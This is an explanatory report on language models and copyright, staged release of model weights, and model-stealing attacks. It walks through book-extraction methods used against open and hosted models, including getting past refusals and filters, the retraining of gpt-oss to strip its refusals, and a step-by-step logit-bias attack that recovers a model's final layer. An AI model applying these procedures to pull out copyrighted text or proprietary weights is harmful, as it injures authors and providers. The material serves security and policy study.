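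The filters mattered because Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the authors' books almost word for word and could have recited them. The absence of copied text in Claude's answers supported Anthropic on three of the four fair-use factors. It helped show that the training served a new purpose. It made copying whole books more reasonable because, as Leval had held in the Google case, the amount that reaches the public matters most. It also meant that Claude wasn't supplying substitutes for the books. *From Books to Bots* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, therefore advised developers to install robust output filters.

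But Alsup didn't decide how well the filters worked against someone determined to extract a book, because the authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave anyone infringing text. In the Google case, by contrast, the plaintiffs' researchers had spent weeks trying to extract the books. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would make "a different case", which the authors were free to bring. The parties settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement resolves only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works.

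### How a book can be in the weights

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next in the training text more likely. The model mostly learns general patterns of language this way. For some passages, though, the correct next token becomes almost certain at every step, and the model can then write out the whole passage. Researchers don't fully understand why this happens with some texts and not others, but repetition in the training data makes it more likely.

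The weights contain no readable pages. In The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026), Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, said he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or "a set of instructions that allows us to create a copy" on request.

A model is likely to reproduce a long passage exactly only if each token is almost certain, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, the model produces the exact passage only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). For an even chance, each token needs a probability of about 98.6%.

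Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used this arithmetic to test 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated the test to the end of the book. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%.

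Text outside a model's training data falls far below that threshold, even though the threshold sounds low. Excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely passage in a novel published after the models were trained had a probability of about one ten-trillionth of the threshold.

Most of the models had memorized very little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized some books so much more than others that an average over all books is almost useless for judging a particular one. It passed the test on about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet the passages it had memorized covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The share was about 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and rose to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied 800 tokens of context instead of 50. The share was under 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard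 Kadrey, who was suing Meta.

This test would be useless for stealing a book, because the tester has to supply at least half of the text and so must already have it, like the "attacker" with a printed copy whom Judge Chin considered. So Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate a whole book from its opening. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the text "Mr. and Mrs. D" and fed its own output back to it, 50 tokens at a time. Their program supplied the chapter headings when the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter*, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, with no output filter in the way.

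### Four hosted models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing was possible through a developer's API. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave the model a short opening from the book, then repeatedly asked it to continue without supplying any more of the text.

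Hosted models rarely reproduce a long text perfectly, so the researchers needed a measure that would tolerate small errors without counting coincidences:

1. Split the book and the model's output into words, and find the runs of identical words that appear in the same order in both.
2. Join runs with gaps of at most two words between them, and discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of at most ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
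4. Count the matching words that are left and divide by the length of the book.

This strict measure excludes words in the gaps, counts repeated passages once, and may exclude a correct passage in the wrong place. The table below shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which has about 82,000 words. The paper's headline shares are slightly higher than those calculated from its word counts, so the table includes both.

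| Model | Share recovered (headline) | Share from word counts | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 92.3% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 74.0% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 69.0% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers first had to overcome refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted early runs with Gemini but didn't prevent later ones. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. More intensive runs recovered more from it, so its 4% reflects its refusals as well as how much text it memorized.

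*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but 35 of the 45 main runs recovered about 10% of the book or less. The researchers had mostly picked books that Llama was known to have memorized, and they tuned the settings for each model, so they would presumably recover less of a typical book. All four models failed on the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. As expected, they also failed on a novel published in July 2025, after their training. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the settings differed.

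### Scattered strips and continuous text

In the Google case, weeks of searching uncovered less than 16% of any book. Nine of the 45 runs with hosted models exceeded that figure, seven of them with books still in copyright. The percentages understate the difference because the text recovered from Google was more fragmented. The 222 strips from *Ball Four* averaged about 52 words each and were mostly scattered. Ahmed and colleagues' measure excludes anything under 100 words, so it would probably exclude most of those strips. Gemini's longest passage from *Harry Potter* was 9,070 words, almost as long as all the strips from *The Superlawyers* combined.

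Google fixed the position of its strips so that nobody could use the end of one to find the next and continue through the book. A language model allows this because it is built to continue text, and each answer provides the starting point for the next. Grok 3 produced about 70% of *Harry Potter* in 52 further requests, whereas a reader using snippet view needs at least 128 searches to see 16% of a 300-page book. A daily cap would have to be very low to stop someone who needs only 52 requests.

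A developer also can't block strips of a book's text inside a model in advance. It has to train the model to refuse, or filter the output for book text after the model generates it, and the filter may have to check a long series of answers together.

One advantage of snippet view for readers is that every word in a snippet comes from the book. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued *The Hobbit*, it generated about 167,000 words, of which about 67,000 counted as Tolkien's. Grok 3 generated about 251,000 words from the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, and fewer than 4,000 counted as Martin's. Someone without the book would struggle to tell which parts were genuine, so the output can replace a book only in the few cases where the model has memorized nearly all of it.

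Leval argued that hardly anyone would collect snippets when the book itself costs so little. That still applies to Claude's copy of *Harry Potter*, which cost $120 to recover. It doesn't apply to Gemini's copy, which had large gaps but cost less than most paperbacks and was recovered by a program rather than by weeks of human labour. Cooper and colleagues still doubt that people will use models this way, since "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". That seems right for books, because pirated copies already exist, but it would be less reassuring for a text that is available nowhere else.

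### What the developers say

According to The Atlantic, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google said much the same. When the New York Times alleged that GPT-4 could reproduce dozens of its articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had violated OpenAI's terms of service by using "deceptive prompts". It called such reproduction "a rare bug" that it was trying to eliminate.

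"Rare" is defensible as a description of the average, given Llama's 0.6%. The denial that models store copies is much harder to defend given Llama's reproduction of *Harry Potter*, unless "copy" means only a file that someone can open. The complaint about prompts is partly justified, because Cooper and colleagues agree that a user who works hard to extract a text is partly responsible. But it doesn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which complied with a plain request.

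Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app, though the researchers don't claim their findings were the reason. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some systems. Developers have since released newer models, so these results don't show how well current filters work. A developer can replace a hosted model or its filters, but Meta can't do this for the copies of Llama 3.1 70B that people have already downloaded.

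Filters may also be weakest where developers let customers train a hosted model further. A 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that such training on one novelist's books could make a model reproduce passages by more than 30 unrelated authors verbatim, and concluded that this undermines a key premise of the recent fair-use rulings. Preventing memorization is probably the more durable remedy. Removing duplicate texts from the training data helps, but it wouldn't remove a famous book that websites quote at length in thousands of places.

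### Courts on memorized text

Two days after Alsup's order, another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, the case that involved *Sandman Slim*. According to The Atlantic, the judge relied on expert testimony that Llama could reproduce no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. The reliability of a finding that a model can't recite a book depends on how thoroughly the testers tried to extract the text.

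The judge in Kadrey also criticized Alsup for brushing aside the harm that AI-generated books could do to the market for human ones. If that harm counts, the comparison with snippet limits is much less useful to developers. An output filter can block a copy of a novel, but it isn't designed to block a new novel that competes with the original.

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court went further on memorization, ruling against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot had responded to simple queries by reproducing verbatim large parts of lyrics by nine well-known German authors, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages.

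Song lyrics, like the haiku and dictionary entries that Google keeps out of snippet view, are short enough for a chatbot to give in full in one answer, so a limit on answer length has to be very tight to protect them. The German court in GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI also rejected the idea that users were to blame. According to the court's press release, as relayed in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the prompts were simple, and OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for what its models memorized.

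The holding about the model's weights matters more for the comparison with Google Books. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated the memorized lyrics inside the model as one reproduction and the chatbot's output as another. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows some automated copying for analysis, didn't cover the training. Alsup had assumed that Claude's models held compressed copies of books and excused those copies, partly because the public never saw the text. On the Munich court's reasoning, the weights would still contain an unlawful copy even if a filter blocked all memorized text from the output.

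The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. If the reasoning survives the appeal and other courts adopt it, developers of open-weight models have the most to lose. Cooper and colleagues point out that a court could treat each download of such a model as distribution of every book it has memorized. They conservatively estimate that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded a million times.

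## Staged release of model weights, from GPT-2 to open-weight models

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, but it can decide what to publish first and how long to wait before publishing more. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights.

### Four sizes in nine months

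OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of February 14, explained that the company was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. OpenAI published a much smaller version and code for generating text, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to keep their number small at first while people discussed the risks.

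In May, OpenAI decided to publish the larger versions one at a time and assess the effects of each. Meanwhile, it shared the biggest versions privately with research partners. Partners at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found text from three of the four sizes.

| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
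| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Each version was a complete model, so nobody could combine the smaller ones into the full one. But the smaller versions could still do harm. The May version had less than a quarter of the full model's parameters, yet people found its text nearly as credible.

Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse, useful applications and attempts to replicate the model. It also considered how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size. It couldn't see what people did with the weights on their own computers, so it relied partly on experts' guesses. By November, OpenAI had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence of misuse. This is mildly reassuring about the smaller versions, but less so about the full model, because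 OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more coherent.

The partners did show that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

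Work on detection had modest results. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it correctly flags 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones.

Many critics doubted that withholding the weights would keep the model scarce. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that training an equivalent would cost about $100,000, including trial and error. He welcomed the couple of months that withholding the weights would give everyone to prepare, but noted that the price would stop small organizations but not a foreign government that wanted to disrupt an election. He didn't know whether OpenAI should release the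 model.

Several groups had privately replicated GPT-2 by August, and then one published its version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no language modelling experience had trained a full-size model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. For roughly the last two months of its staged release, OpenAI was therefore withholding a model even though anyone could download a near equivalent. It kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete test case.

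In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, argued that withholding the model slowed down defenders more than imitators, because large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little for a model that was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Huyen's view seems about right. OpenAI gained roughly six months, which it could do little to extend once others had the same model. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the risk and benefit analyses it conducted between releases.

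### Why weights have no snippets

Part of a weights file generally won't run on its own, because a language model produces each token by passing its input through a series of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. Someone who has only the first third of the file can't finish the calculation.

Engineers can make a model cheaper to run by deleting carefully chosen weights or storing weights less precisely. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that such techniques can reduce performance somewhat, but the aim is to preserve as much of it as possible. A fraction of a weights file is therefore likely to be either nearly useless or nearly as good as the whole, depending on whether engineers chose it to preserve performance.

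In Shevlane's example of partial disclosure, *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) published three sizes of the DialoGPT model without the decoder. A decoder picks the next token using the probabilities that the model calculates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It is the least distinctive part of such a system, since much the same decoder works for other models of this type. DialoGPT used GPT-2's design, and OpenAI had published code for generating text with GPT-2 months earlier. The project's web page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), pointed readers to several substitute decoders, one of them ten lines long.

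Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration site where visitors could talk to the chatbot but couldn't remove the controls on toxic replies. This was a workable restricted tier, but anyone could avoid its restrictions by downloading the weights and writing ten lines of code.

A developer that releases a model in stages can withhold later versions but cannot recall those it has already published. In August 2019, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, might change its plan to publish the full model. If OpenAI had cancelled that release, the three smaller versions would have stayed in circulation.

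### Smaller, later or filtered

Developers that don't want to publish their best model in full can publish a smaller one, delay the release, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. None of these is much like Google Books' snippet view or limited preview.

Publishing a smaller model is like giving readers full view of a different, shorter book, which they can keep. Releasing the smaller model protects the public only if the dangerous ability requires a larger one, and the credibility scores suggest that GPT-2's ability to mislead people mostly did not require one.

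Delaying a release has a closer counterpart in Google Books, where a book moves into full view when its copyright expires. But copyright lasts for decades, and most books have stopped selling by the time it expires, whereas the GPT-2 delay lasted nine months. Waiting helps only if the danger shrinks in the meantime. That might happen with software flaws, which defenders can fix, but it seems less likely with a recipe for a pathogen. A developer may also lose control of the delay. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

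Filtering, which amounts to full view of a book with a chapter missing, is the most selective of these options, but it doesn't always work. Zhang and colleagues removed Reddit replies that contained phrases from a large blocklist and excluded many forums likely to be offensive, yet DialoGPT still produced toxic replies. In 2025, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and roughly halved the data from several other biology-related sources. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been halved. This is evidence only against halving, since a model can learn a fact from half as many documents, and Bengio and colleagues report much better results from thorough filtering.

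### OpenAI's worst-case test

By 2025 OpenAI's worries about open weights had moved from fake news to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger by checking how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that such tests cover only the published version, which an attacker can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they therefore retrained it as an attacker might.

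OpenAI researchers imagined a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It lost little of its ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on puzzles from hacking competitions.

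The comparison set was three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

The biology training worked fairly well. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model beat o3 on one, by one point, and lost on the rest. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The hacking training achieved very little. The model mostly failed through general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and none of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints.

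Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They hadn't retrained the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens their conclusion. They are less certain that they found gpt-oss's limits, because their training sets were small and they didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

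The study is a big improvement on counting refusals, but judging each release by what it adds can let risk build up. If every developer may publish a model up to three points better than the best open one, the best open model could be thirty points better after ten releases without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and want developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's reasoning in 2019 had the same weakness. It became more inclined to publish the full GPT-2 because the model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had already published.

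### How far open weights lag in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours openness, put the general gap at about four months in September. On one index of overall ability cited in the report, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

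The gap in hacking ability is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

All these lags are shorter than the nine months for which OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. Closed models now go through an unplanned staged release, in which one company offers an ability on its own servers and another publishes weights with a similar ability a few months later. If the lag persists, a company that restricts its hosted model's hacking skills can expect to delay their spread by about half a year. That may be enough time to fix many software flaws, but the company can't extend the delay alone. This estimate is uncertain because test scores are an imperfect guide to real attacks, and the second developer may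 filter its training data or decide not to publish.

### Published and usable

Solaiman's gradient of release has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study and audit a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over misuse. Solaiman's review of 2018 to 2022 found that developers became more likely to restrict language models after GPT-2. The exceptions were mostly models with fewer than six billion parameters and those from groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI and BigScience. This pattern has weakened now that open-weight models closely trail the best closed models.

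The gradient describes what a developer makes available. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues argue that availability is a poor guide to who can use a model. They propose looking at resources (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, interfaces and tools) and utility (such as whether the model works in the user's language).

By their early 2025 figures, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B required at least eight specialized processors, which cost about $200,000 in total, excluding servers. DeepSeek v3 required about $256,000 worth of processors. But anyone with a browser could use closed models such as GPT-4. A malicious person with few technical skills might therefore get more help from a closed model with a good chat interface than from an open-weight model they couldn't run.

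This expense is not a safeguard, because users can rent processors by the hour, other companies host open-weight models cheaply, and small models derived from larger ones can run on a personal computer. Hardware costs also restrict access by wealth rather than intent, as Howard observed about GPT-2.

### The case for openness

The strongest practical argument for open weights is that they give users control. Someone who runs a model locally can keep sensitive data private, adapt the model freely and keep using the same version for years, whereas an API provider can change or withdraw a model without notice. Developers cannot recall weights once they release them, which is alarming when the user is a criminal but an advantage for a hospital or small business that depends on the model.

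Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives examples of people whom commercial providers might never have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Krikorian says they couldn't have rented such tools. Open weights also help researchers, since some work on how models function requires access to the weights. Releasing weights also spreads power beyond the few large companies that would otherwise decide what the technology does and whose values it reflects.

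Most of these benefits, including a cassava app, don't require the most capable model. Countering concentrated power, however, would take models close to the frontier, because much weaker ones would leave the large companies' advantage intact.

Hugh Zhang made perhaps the best case for publishing GPT-2, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished "deceptive" technologies, which lose much of their power once the public knows about them, from "destructive" ones, which don't. People learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop, and he expected them to do the same with text. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, countered that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

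Zhang's distinction remains more relevant than the dispute about GPT-2. He listed laboratory-made viruses among the technologies that society should restrict, because knowing about a virus doesn't protect anyone from it. Even for GPT-2, he was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. The biological abilities that Wallace and colleagues tested are much closer to the technologies he wanted restricted than to those he wanted published.

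## Recovering a model's weights through its interface or by theft

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, someone can try to work them out from the model's outputs or break into the servers and copy the file. The first method resembles the attempt by the Authors Guild's researchers to piece books together from snippets. It has so far recovered one layer of a commercial model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in API fees.

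### A toy model with five words

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. By that stage it has condensed the whole prompt into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector. The final layer is a matrix *W* with one row of *h* weights for each token, and the scores are simply

scores = *W* × hidden vector.

The attack is possible because *h*, the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary, typically a few thousand compared with about 100,000 tokens. The 100,000 or so scores the model produces therefore contain only a few thousand numbers' worth of information.

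Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of 2. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

| Word | Row of *W* | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| swims | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| barks | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | −4 |

An outsider sees only the last three columns. In every row, prompt C's score is twice A's score minus B's. Any three score vectors from this model are linearly dependent, even though each has five entries, because three lists of two numbers are always linearly dependent and multiplying them by *W* preserves the dependence. An outsider can therefore learn that *h* is 2 by collecting score vectors until each new one is a linear combination of the earlier ones.

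Rounding errors blur the dependence in a real model, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in the singular values of the collected scores. These values measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at the 2,047th value. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 but appeared to be 757 wide, because it barely uses 11 of its dimensions at ordinary precision.

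The same outputs reveal most of *W*. In the toy example, columns A and B form a five-by-two table that equals *W* multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix, *G*. Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can completely remove the uncertainty about *G* in a model of the usual design, because someone could alter *W* and make the opposite change in the earlier layers without changing any output. Their method therefore recovers *W* up to a linear change. In the toy model, *W* has ten numbers and *G* leaves four of them undetermined.

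### Reading 100,000 scores five at a time

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's showed log-probabilities, or "logprobs" (the logarithms of the probabilities), for only the five likeliest tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias, which lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop a model from using a particular word. Together the two features gave away everything:

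1. Send a prompt and note the likeliest token, which serves as a reference.
2. Send the prompt again with a large bonus for four other tokens, so that they join the reference token in the top five.
3. Subtract the bonus and compare each of the four with the reference token. This gives their true relative scores.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until the whole vocabulary is covered.
5. Do the same for more than *h* different prompts.

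For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 25,000 requests per prompt. The limit of five is much like Google's limit of three strips per search, and users can get around both by changing the request to see something else. Google also blocked 22% of the text permanently. The API had no such block, and adding one would have helped only a little. Withholding the scores of 22% of tokens would protect those tokens' rows of *W*, but an attacker could still find the width from the scores of any set of more than *h* tokens.

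A tighter cap doesn't solve the problem either. Carlini and colleagues designed an attack on a hypothetical API that shows only the top token's logprob and lets users adjust a token's score only by lowering it by 1. Lowering another token's score makes the top token slightly more likely, and an attacker can calculate the other token's probability from the size of the change. This attack was less precise, but it needed only about one request per score.

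OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. After they allowed for the unknown linear change, the typical error was at most 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers deleted the data.

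The estimate of $2,000 covers as many as 400 million requests, so each one costs a tiny fraction of a cent.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same leak and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). For gpt-3.5-turbo, they saw a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, but a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have many more.

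### Half a percent of the model

The final layer makes up a smaller share of larger models, so the attack recovers the smallest share of the models most worth stealing. Meta has published the design of Llama 3.1 405B, whose final layer has 128,256 rows of 16,384 numbers. That is about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the model, and the unknown matrix *G* would leave some 268 million of them undetermined. By the same calculation, the final layer is about 1.5% of Llama 3 70B and 37% of the tiny Pythia-70M.

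The attack probably can't be extended to the other layers, according to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). It relies on the final step being a plain multiplication, and the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps that break the method. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, although it might help with other attacks.

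The recovered layer is a far smaller share of a large model than the share of a book that snippet searches revealed, and it can't produce any text without the rest. By the Second Circuit's test, it falls far short of a substitute for the whole model. But Google chose which snippets to block, whereas a model's deeper layers are protected only because nobody has published a method for recovering them, and one could appear even if the API stays the same.

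### How the providers responded

The researchers had thought of the attack in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

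The attack still works under the restriction, but it is roughly ten times as expensive. Without logprobs, an attacker can raise a token's score until it becomes the model's top choice, and the size of the increase needed reveals the original score. The best version of this method took 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 before the restriction.

Finlayson and colleagues found a way to recover some of the lost efficiency. In the toy model, if you already have the columns for A and B, the scores for "cat" and "dog" on prompt C are enough to work out the other three. With a real model, once someone has collected *h* full outputs, each further output requires only about *h* scores instead of 100,000. The initial collection is expensive, but one person can publish it for everyone else to use.

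Removing logit bias altogether would stop every method they knew of, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the form of an answer. Finlayson and colleagues thought the providers didn't need to change anything. The space in which a model's scores lie works like a signature that customers can use to detect an unannounced change of model, or to catch a company passing off someone else's open-weight model as its own. A competitor gains almost nothing from knowing the width. Finlayson and colleagues have a decent case about the attack as it stood in 2024, but the providers' better argument is that they couldn't know what the next attack would recover.

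Carlini and colleagues also considered having the provider cap the number of biased requests for any one prompt. The provider would have to record what every user had asked and pool the records across accounts, because an attacker could open several. Google Books' limited preview has the same problems. The researchers also considered padding the final layer with dimensions that do nothing, and used this method to make the smallest GPT-2 appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide.

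*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted models. The exact extraction attacks it describes still rely on logprobs or logit bias, and it concludes that interface design directly determines how well a provider can keep its model confidential.

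### Attempts to recover more, or with less

The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues also gives the best estimate of what a more exact copy of the final layer would require. Most models normalize the hidden vector just before the final layer, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere. *W* stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid to the model's outputs would remove part of the uncertainty in *G*. The number of outputs required grows with the square of the width, the price with slightly more than the cube, and the computing time with the sixth power, so doubling the width multiplies the computing time by 64.

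The method worked on a model with 1 million parameters. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the requests alone would have cost about $150,000, and for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, more than $16 million. Fitting the ellipsoid for a model of that size would take thousands of years on the researchers' 64 processors, though they extrapolated that figure from very small cases and can't rule out a faster method.

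Other researchers have studied what an API can leak even when it returns very little. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, identified the number format a model uses for its scores from a single request. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) uses the fact that computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. By adding biases of carefully chosen sizes and watching which token the model picks, an attacker can learn the absolute level of the scores, even if the API returns no probabilities. The earlier attacks couldn't recover this level. The method works only under particular assumptions about the arithmetic, and the paper examines a simple countermeasure, subtracting the highest score before adding the bias.

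*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) offers the closest thing to a snippet rule. An API that gives only the order of the tokens, without their scores, still reveals the model's width and an approximation of its final layer if the ranking is long enough. For Pythia-70M, a ranking of the top 512 tokens was enough to identify the model, but the final layer recovered from it resembled the real one less than a sister model's did. A provider could thus let customers check which model they are using without giving away its final layer, though this result comes from a model thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

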